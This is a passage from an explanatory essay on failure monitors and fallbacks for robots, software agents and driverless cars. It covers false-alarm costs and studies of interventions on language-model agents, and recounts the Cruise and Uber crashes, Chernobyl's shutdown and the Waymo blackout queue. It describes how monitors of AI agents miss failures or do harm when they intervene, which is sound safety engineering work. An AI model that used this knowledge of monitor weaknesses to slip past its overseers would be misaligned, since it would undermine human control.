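Computing a new plan normally takes 0.3 seconds, during which the robot keeps following the old one. Liu and colleagues varied this response lag and let the robot make further repairs when needed:

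| Response lag | Disturbed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 55.8% |
| 0.1 s | 53.2% |
| 0.3 s | 47.6% |
| 0.5 s | 42.0% |
| 1 s | 31.4% |

A robot that ignored the alarm and waited for its next scheduled look succeeded in 34% of runs. With a lag of one second, acting on the alarm was therefore slightly worse than ignoring it.

Stronger disturbances were easier to detect, as change-detection theory predicts, but harder to repair. Between light disturbances and heavy ones, which the monitor hadn't seen in training, the share of timely alarms rose from 71% to 82%, while the share of recoverable cases fell from 90% to 42%. (The timely share presumably leaves out unrecoverable cases, since otherwise it couldn't exceed the recoverable share.) Success fell from 50% to 34%, so alarms can be timely more often on the most dangerous faults even when the system as a whole does worse.

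CheckVLA also did fairly well on failures that nobody caused deliberately. People who couldn't see the alarms marked the last recoverable moment in 186 such failures, and 70% of the alarms were timely. The robot's overall success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.9%. All of these results come from simulation.

### How many false alarms can a robot afford?

Even an alarm that arrives in time can cause a net loss. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate whether it does for a simple fallback, in which the robot stops, someone resets the scene and the robot tries again. They measure all losses in resets and assume that the time taken by a typical successful run is worth a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, that run takes 97 steps, so each step counts as c = 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 resets.

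A correct alarm saves surprisingly little. The failed run would have needed a reset anyway, so stopping at step t_d instead of the final step T_f saves only the time in between, which is worth

c × (T_f − t_d)

A false alarm costs a reset plus a complete new attempt at the task, less the time the interrupted run would still have needed:

1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)

Here C is the expected cost of completing a task without any alarms, t_fa is the step when the false alarm comes, and T_s is the step when the run would have succeeded. C includes the cost of any further failures and resets.

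Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and f the share of successful runs that it interrupts. The alarm breaks even when its savings equal its costs:

p × d × c × (T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)]

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c × (T_s − t_fa)]

The published figures for the monitor that watches for lack of movement are:

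| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail, p | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures caught, d | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average step of a correct alarm, t_d | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Length of a failed run, T_f | 220 | 220 |
| Average step of a false alarm, t_fa | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| When the interrupted run would have succeeded, T_s | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| Cost per task without alarms, C | 0.297 | 0.255 |
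| Affordable false-alarm rate, f* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

In 1,000 runs of OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 fail and the monitor catches about 121 of them. Each catch saves 87 steps, or 0.09 resets, for a total of 10.8 resets. Each false alarm wastes 1.24 resets, so the monitor breaks even at 8.7 false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of 1.01%. It raises about 63, which waste 78 resets.

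The net loss is 67 resets per 1,000 runs. About 800 of those runs end in a completed task, so the monitor adds 0.084 resets per completed task. The designers had aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is five times too high.

Better detection would help less than one might expect. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step could tolerate a false-alarm rate of only about 3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2% with π0.5. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and fallback raised no alarms in the final test.

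Alarms are worth more when failures are common. With noise added to OpenVLA-OFT's movements to make it fail more often, the trained classifier saved money in three of six tests. With the recovery script as the fallback, the monitors' extra costs were between a third and a thirteenth of what they were with a reset, though on the altered tasks no monitor reliably beat doing nothing.

This was hard to see from standard detection scores. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. All 262 failures were runs that reached the time limit, so scoring runs by elapsed time alone gives a perfect AUROC of 1. The monitor that watches for lack of movement scored 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 over just the early part. A rule that stopped every run still going at step 168 added only 0.004 resets per task, far fewer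 than the monitor added.

### Software agents that do worse when corrected

Software agents show the same gap between predicting failures and preventing them. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent retry, or left the action in place and warned the agent.

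They tested three agents on HotPotQA, which consists of questions that need several facts, GAIA, which needs tools and web searches, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The table compares each agent's success rate without interventions with its best result with them:

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
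| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The explanation is similar to the break-even calculation for robots. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that interventions rescue, and b the share of successes that they break. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × b

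so interventions help only if p is greater than b / (r + b). In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and b about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, close to the 4.7 that they observed. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small trial of this kind before anyone turns interventions on.

Earlier alarms were not better here. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in an agent's first two steps. Often the agent already had the right answer, but then abandoned it, started an unnecessary search and triggered more interventions. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 51% of the time with the trained monitor and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments.

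Even with perfect prediction, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but that works only if the worse run can be discarded, which isn't possible if the agent has, for example, deleted a database.

A monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognising difficult tasks, even if it detects nothing about how the current run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), which studies coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

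### Predicting whether help will work

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, train a monitor directly on that question. They replay an ALFWorld agent's run to a chosen point and try three options from there: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. This gives the value of every option at the same moment, whereas ordinary records show only what the agent did.

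When the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of moments and quitting in 48%. The risk score didn't distinguish between these cases. One correction made the probabilities more accurate, reducing the average error in a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but it didn't improve the decisions because it left the moments ranked in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor to predict how well a handover would turn out instead of whether the agent would fail, keeping the inputs, learning method and decision rule the same. The average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth about 1 and failure about −1.

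They then used 300 new tasks to test a controller trained this way. It could hand a task over to a stronger language model, GPT-5.4. It handed over 35% of the tasks, and the overall success rate was 45%. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48%, and the success rate was 37%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

The improvement was much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only fallback was for the same model to check its own answer. This fallback rarely worked, so timing it well could help only a little.

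### When failure does real harm

These conclusions consider only the effort of getting tasks done, and they can reverse if a failure also damages something. Suppose that every OpenVLA-OFT failure that runs to the end also breaks an object whose loss counts as much as one reset, and that a correct alarm prevents this. Each correct alarm then saves 1.09 resets instead of 0.09. A new attempt after a false alarm also becomes riskier, which raises C from 0.30 to 0.46. The maximum acceptable false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 11%, so the monitor with a rate of 7.25% becomes worth using. If losing the object counts as much as ten resets, the maximum is about 50%.

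A safe fallback works only if the alarm comes before the damage. The monitor's correct alarms came at step 133 on average, so if the object breaks when the robot drops it at step 80, most of them come too late to prevent the damage and only save time.

The published calculation leaves out damage. It also relies on assumed values, although the conclusion about this monitor stayed the same when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues valued a typical run at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. All the runs were simulated, all the failures were timeouts, and there was only one recovery script. A real robot could break things, and its resets might be slow or dangerous.

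The calculation doesn't apply to catastrophic harm, because it assumes that the robot can always reset and try again until it succeeds. After a permanent failure, there is no next attempt, and no number of saved resets makes up for it. Plaut and colleagues use a more appropriate standard, the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe.

The recoverability horizon doesn't apply directly either. A robot that can no longer finish its task may still be able to stop without hurting anyone, so an alarm after the horizon can be early enough to prevent harm. But a fallback that works half the time is far too unreliable when a failure could kill someone. To show with 95% confidence that a fallback works at least 99.9% of the time from a single state, engineers would need about 3,000 restarts without a failure, whereas *RESCUE* used between 4 and 32.

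Shangguan and colleagues could check their deadlines on a real robot because dropping a box does little harm. Nobody could find the last safe moment to stop a lorry this way, because it would have to crash repeatedly. A simulator could run that many crashes, but a misspecification alarm would cast doubt on its results too.

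## Is stopping safe after an alarm?

Stopping is a good fallback for most robot arms and a disastrous one for an aeroplane in flight. For a car, it depends on where the car is and what it has just hit. A stop is safe only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The stopped system stays safe with nobody controlling it.
2. The system can reach the stopped state from its present state without causing harm on the way.
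3. Nothing depends on the service that ends.
4. Stopping doesn't worsen harm that is already under way.

A Simplex designer would check conditions 1 and 2 anyway, because together they make a state recoverable when the fallback is to stop. Conditions 3 and 4 are easier to miss, because a model of the machine may leave out the people who rely on it or anyone it has already injured.

### An arm, a car, an aeroplane and a reactor

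A factory arm usually meets all four conditions. Its brakes engage when the power goes off, it comes to rest quickly, and the factory loses only some production. But a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load. And if the arm has trapped somebody's hand against a bench, stopping will keep the hand trapped, so people nearby need a way to release the brakes.

A car that stops in a live lane is stable, but other vehicles may still hit it. Suppose it stops just beyond a bend, where drivers can see it from only 80 metres away. A driver who arrives at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop, and so hits the car at about 22 metres per second.

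Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that stopping assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary car. In one incident they list, from 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. Cars that run the same software can all raise the same alarm at once, so stopping may be unsafe for a fleet even when it is safe for a single car.

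An aeroplane in flight has to reach a runway before it can stop safely, which takes working controls and often many minutes. During take-off, stopping can go from safe to unsafe within seconds, because above a certain speed there isn't enough runway left to stop.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. This decay heat is roughly 6% of full power just after shutdown and 1% an hour later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second. Cooling therefore has to continue long after shutdown. If the pumps run on the reactor's own electricity, shutdown also cuts off their supply, so they need another source.

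Software can fail the first condition too. If an agent stops halfway through moving money between two accounts, the money may have left one without reaching the other.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was crossing a junction in San Francisco. In the next lane, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

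Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, gives a timeline based on an investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired:

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
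| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

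The software ordered the car to brake half a second after the woman entered the lane, and braking immediately would have avoided the collision. But a separate error caused the dragging. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay where it was after others, depending on who was involved, which part of the car they hit and how severe the collision seemed. Because the software had classified this collision as a side impact, the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

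The software lost track of her before the impact, and she then fell mostly out of view of the car's laser sensor (lidar). A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. Pulling over also had little benefit. According to Cruise, the car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map hid this, which contributed to the decision to move.

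Carrier Management reported that Exponent found no problem with the sensors. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Such a driver wouldn't have needed to know what the car had hit to decide to stop.

Choosing the best fallback here required a diagnosis, which the software had to make from the same poor information that had made the situation doubtful. It had braked for an object it couldn't identify, in case the object was a person. Two seconds later, it decided that driving was safe based on its interpretation of the collision.

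A rough calculation shows how confident it should have been. Let q be the chance that somebody is under the car, D the harm of dragging them and B the harm of blocking the lane while someone checks. Moving is better only if

q × D < B

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as briefly blocking a city lane, the car should stay put unless q is below 1 in 10,000. An estimate that low can't be justified after the car has hit something that might be a person and then lost sight of it. Waiting would also have done little harm, since the remote staff connected within 5 seconds and could see and hear what had happened.

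The dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet. The vehicle stopped because the wheel's motion no longer matched the expected motion. This ended the dragging even though the software still hadn't detected that a person was trapped.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal reliably. It recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. The company said the car would have remained stationary with the corrected version.

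### What is a minimal risk condition?

The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue normally. Koopman objects to the word "minimal" because the car only has to reach a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and nobody has to show that the risk is as low as possible. He argues that after a collision a car shouldn't move until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone under the car. He thinks a short wait for remote help is justified, even if the public is impatient with robotaxis that block traffic. He suspects that complaints about earlier blockages may have influenced Cruise's design.

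Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, agree that a minimal risk condition isn't necessarily safe, because it is only the least risky state available in the circumstances.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a fully automated vehicle to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving or if it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe. The manoeuvre must allow for any damage to the brakes or steering.

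After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. It can't resume normal operation until its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is safe. These requirements might not have prevented the dragging, because they don't specify whether a car that has just stopped may first drive to a better place, and they allow self-checks alone to clear the car to resume. A self-check that relied on the same misclassification of the collision could still clear the car. Kröger and Brettin note that an international standard, ISO 23793-1, is stricter and always requires a person to be involved before the vehicle resumes.

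The amendment *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) keeps these rules but adds a simpler one for cars that park themselves. If such a car recognises that it has been damaged, it must go directly to the minimal risk condition. This suits a car park, where these cars may travel at no more than 30 kilometres per hour and a stationary car is less of a hazard than on a motorway.

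A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent one of them, draft Regulation No. 185, to member countries on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months.

The UN drafts use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. SAE, the engineering body that defined the levels of driving automation, noted in its comment on the draft, *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers wouldn't have to report a vehicle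 that reached the condition in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place.

### A shutdown that increased the power

Pulling over was a complicated response that needed a correct diagnosis. But even a simple shutdown can cause harm if the system is in the wrong state when it begins. At the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in 1986, inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor probably helped to destroy it.

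*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, describes the reactor's control rods. Control rods absorb neutrons, which slows the chain reaction. At Chernobyl, most of the rods also had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. The graphite was there to keep water out of the space left when operators withdrew a rod, because water absorbs far more neutrons than graphite does.

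When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, so for the first few seconds the shutdown strengthened the chain reaction in the lower part of the core. The absorbing part of the rod was entering at the top, but the two halves of the core behaved almost like separate reactors, so it did little to slow the reaction in the lower half.

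A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully. At that average speed, the graphite would need about 3 seconds to displace the bottom 1.25 metres of water. An operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the first signals of a dangerous rise in power came at 01:23:43.

The match in timing doesn't prove that the rods started the runaway. The reactor was already unstable because extra steam in its core increased its power, which produced more steam. The flow of cooling water was also falling during a test. The IAEA group concluded that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor, but that nobody may ever know for certain. A failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have started a similar accident.

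In the terms used for Simplex, the reactor was no longer in a recoverable state when the shutdown began. If enough rods had been partly inserted beforehand, with their absorbing tips well inside the core, further insertion would have reduced the power immediately. The operators had a minimum for this margin, equivalent to 15 inserted rods, but thought of it mainly as a way to keep the power evenly distributed. The computer that calculated the margin took 10 to 15 minutes per update and was about 50 metres from the control desk. The minimum also didn't specify where the rods had to be.

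Engineers had discovered the effect three years earlier at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Testing shutdowns only from ordinary conditions wouldn't have revealed the problem. A fallback needs testing from the unusual states in which it is most likely to be used.

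### Slowing down before stopping

A graded fallback puts limits on a system before stopping it. A robot might first slow down, then stay away from people and edges, and stop only if the evidence gets worse. A software agent might lose permission to delete files or send messages but still be able to read them. The EU rules allow this approach and mention a lower maximum speed as one possible restriction. Kröger and Brettin describe research on letting damaged cars drive under narrower conditions and undamaged cars drive more slowly in freezing weather.

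A mild response can use a more sensitive alarm because a false alarm is less disruptive. Suppose the warehouse robot slows from 2 metres per second to 1 at the threshold that gives one false alarm a minute, and stops at the threshold that gives one a day. The 99th-percentile delay is 3.7 seconds for slowing and 6 seconds for stopping.

| Part of the journey | Distance |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the first alarm at 2 m/s | 7.4 m |
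| Brake lag, then slowing to 1 m/s | 1.9 m |
| Waiting for the second alarm at 1 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Brake lag, then stopping | 0.7 m |
| Total | 11.1 m |

This margin is enough in at least 98% of cases. A robot that continued at full speed until the second alarm would need 14.4 metres to be safe in 99% of cases. However, the graded robot slows down needlessly about once a minute. If it stays at the lower speed for 2 seconds each time, it loses about 3 metres of progress out of every 120.

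Slowing down gives the monitor more time to collect evidence if it postpones the recovery deadline and the readings remain useful. As before, the robot's figures assume that its fault shows as clearly at the lower speed. A software agent restricted to reading files can't delete anything while someone investigates, but its monitor may get no new evidence if the fault affects only deletions.

The reduced mode also has to be safe. An aeroplane that flies too slowly stalls, and a car crawling along a motorway is a hazard. At Chernobyl, the operators ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, and the reactor was highly unstable in that state. In the Cruise case, a slower pull-over would not have been safe either, because any movement could have injured the woman further.

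The choice of steps should therefore depend on how much harm each action could do and how much the system has to know to take it safely. After a collision, a car should normally stay still until someone has checked around and under it, so the graded response begins with a full stop. The EU rules provide for a later move, in which an operator can ask a stopped vehicle to go to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres per hour.

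### The case for a simple stop

A designer could avoid much of this difficulty by making the system stop whenever the alarm sounds. A single response is easier to test. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a driverless car might have to abandon normal driving. If the software chooses among four responses and might misdiagnose the reason, engineers have to consider about 120 combinations of reason and response, rather than about 30 with a single response, in every kind of traffic and weather.

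A simple stop also needs no diagnosis, so it can begin sooner. If the car has only one response to a collision, misclassifying the collision can't trigger the wrong one. A rule that the car must remain stopped after a collision would have prevented the dragging. The car's final stop left a tyre on at least one of the woman's legs, but the emergency crew still asked the remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed her.

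A simple stop can be unsafe because it ignores the surroundings. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the environment should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car that always stops where it is will sometimes stop on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance. Needless stops also waste time and require resets, as they did for the robot arms.

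A reasonable compromise is to stop by default and allow only a few exceptions that engineers have tested. An exception should depend on information that the alarm gives no reason to doubt. For example, a car might leave a railway crossing before stopping if its position is certain and the road ahead is clear. It shouldn't do so based on a map that the alarm has just contradicted, unless another sensor confirms the car's position.

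Designers can make stopping safe in more situations. They can fit a robot arm with a gripper that stays closed without power, keep driverless cars on roads with somewhere to pull over, and give a reactor a cooling system that works without electricity. Restricting where or how a machine operates makes it less useful, but doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing the problem correctly after the alarm. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its default response to an alarm has to be a simple way to keep flying, such as circling at a safe height while the crew works out how to land.

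## Is handing control to a person safe?

Handing control to a person is safe only if something else protects the system until that person has taken over. Like any fallback, a person takes time to respond and sometimes fails. One person can also help only a few machines at a time, so a fallback that works for a single car may not work for a fleet.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The timings here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

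| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | She is partly in the SUV's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and starts a one-second pause |
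| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The pause ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 s | The SUV hits the woman at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software took another 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for people who cross outside a marked crossing, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

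Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression" and added it because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but nothing alerted her when the pause began. By the time it ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision with the braking it was allowed to use. The design didn't permit hard braking just to make a crash less severe, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown.

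An alert at the start of the pause would probably still have been too late. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was then about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking. The recovery deadline was so close that a person would have had no time to react. The software was limited to gentler braking, so even if it had started braking immediately, the SUV would have hit the woman at more than 30 mph.

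The operator could therefore have prevented the crash only by noticing the woman without an alarm. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond. But the operator had spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

This kind of failure is common. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures when failures are rare. The operator had already ridden the same route 73 times with the vehicle driving itself. A better main controller can therefore make a human fallback less reliable, while brakes work just as well when they are rarely needed.

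Uber had removed two other protections. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second operator in each vehicle. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

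When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's system on, removed the pause and put a second operator back in the vehicle. A camera now alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but it tested at no more than 25 mph.

### How long does a driver need?

Drivers usually take two or three seconds to respond to a request to take over, but some take much longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of the time between a request or visible hazard and the driver's first action. The average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

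| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver is using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Driver has already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 s faster |
| Request includes a sound, not just a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers take over faster with practice, and many experiments test the same driver repeatedly, so they probably underestimate how long a real, unexpected takeover would take.

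As with detection delay, the average response time is the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues point out that the slowest drivers determine the risk of a crash, and that averages leave out people who never responded. A quick response isn't necessarily a good one, since drivers with very little time sometimes brake or steer dangerously hard.

Nearly all these studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compares them with data on 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were faster than the simulator drivers, but they were presumably trained test drivers who were already watching the road.

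### Ten seconds, then the car acts

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond by taking over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, starting at least 10 seconds after the demand, or sooner if there is a severe failure.

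The car also has to brake or take other evasive action itself if a collision is imminent, without waiting for the driver. Uber's design instead relied on the operator in the situations where there was least time to act.

Ten seconds is enough time for most drivers to respond, but not all. Liang and colleagues list results from Li and colleagues (2018), in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1 in 80 of these drivers would take more than 10 seconds.

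At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 163 metres to stop. It would therefore have to identify a problem more than half a kilometre ahead to give the driver the full 10 seconds and still have room to stop by itself. The long-range radar on Uber's SUV reached 180 metres. A car can give that much warning of a motorway exit on its map, but not of an object its sensors have only just detected.

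Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, and that beyond a certain point more time doesn't make takeovers much safer. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the new UN rules for automated driving require the car to check that the driver is ready before handing over control.

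### The San Francisco blackout

Remote helpers are usually alert, because answering requests is their job, but they divide their time among many cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. The helper advises the car but doesn't drive it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*).

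According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) later gave California's regulator a timeline. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

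Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so few cars needed someone to come and move them.

The stops still did harm. At a city hearing in March, officials played video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Waymo acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that first responders use to reach Waymo, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority (*Autonomous vehicle driving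 in South of Market*).

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the individual cars, most of which only needed a response to a request. But the software also determined how often the cars sent requests and what they did while waiting.

### Why a queue can grow so quickly

Suppose a company has 500 cars and 10 remote operators, who take 30 seconds to answer each request. Together, the operators can answer 20 requests a minute. Each car drives for a while, asks for help, waits where it is until it gets an answer, and then drives on. (These numbers are invented. Waymo's actual staffing and request rates may be very different.)

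If each car sends a request after 60 minutes of driving, the operators receive about 8 requests a minute. An operator is nearly always free, so a car gets an answer in about 30 seconds.

Now suppose that each car asks after 5 minutes of driving. The operators are busy all the time, but they still answer only 20 requests a minute, so it takes them 25 minutes to answer 500 cars once each. Each car spends 5 of those 25 minutes driving and the rest waiting. The mean wait is

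500/20 − 5 = 20 minutes

which includes the 30 seconds it takes to answer. At any moment, about 400 of the 500 cars are standing still.

| Driving time between requests | Mean wait | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 300 |
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |

The queue starts to build when the driving time falls below about 24.5 minutes, because the operators have no spare capacity. A manager who saw half-minute waits on an ordinary day would have little reason to expect the team to be overwhelmed if requests became only two and a half times as frequent. Doubling the number of operators would cut the 20-minute wait to 7.5 minutes, but answering promptly would take at least 46 operators.

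Real queues can be worse, because a stopped car may block others, which then send their own requests for help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, and suggests that prioritizing requests poorly can make delays compound. For example, answering a request from a car stuck behind another robotaxi achieves nothing until the one in front moves.

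### Shared faults

Cars' requests are spread out when their causes are unrelated. If each car averages 60 minutes of driving between requests, the 10 operators would receive more than 20 in a single minute only about once every four or five days, and they would clear the excess within seconds.

A shared fault removes this protection. If a power cut makes all 500 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits 25 minutes, even if no car makes more than one request that day. Pessimistic agents with the same uncertainty set can also all request help at once, when they are least able to manage without it, because an event that contradicts every model in one agent's set contradicts every model in the others'.

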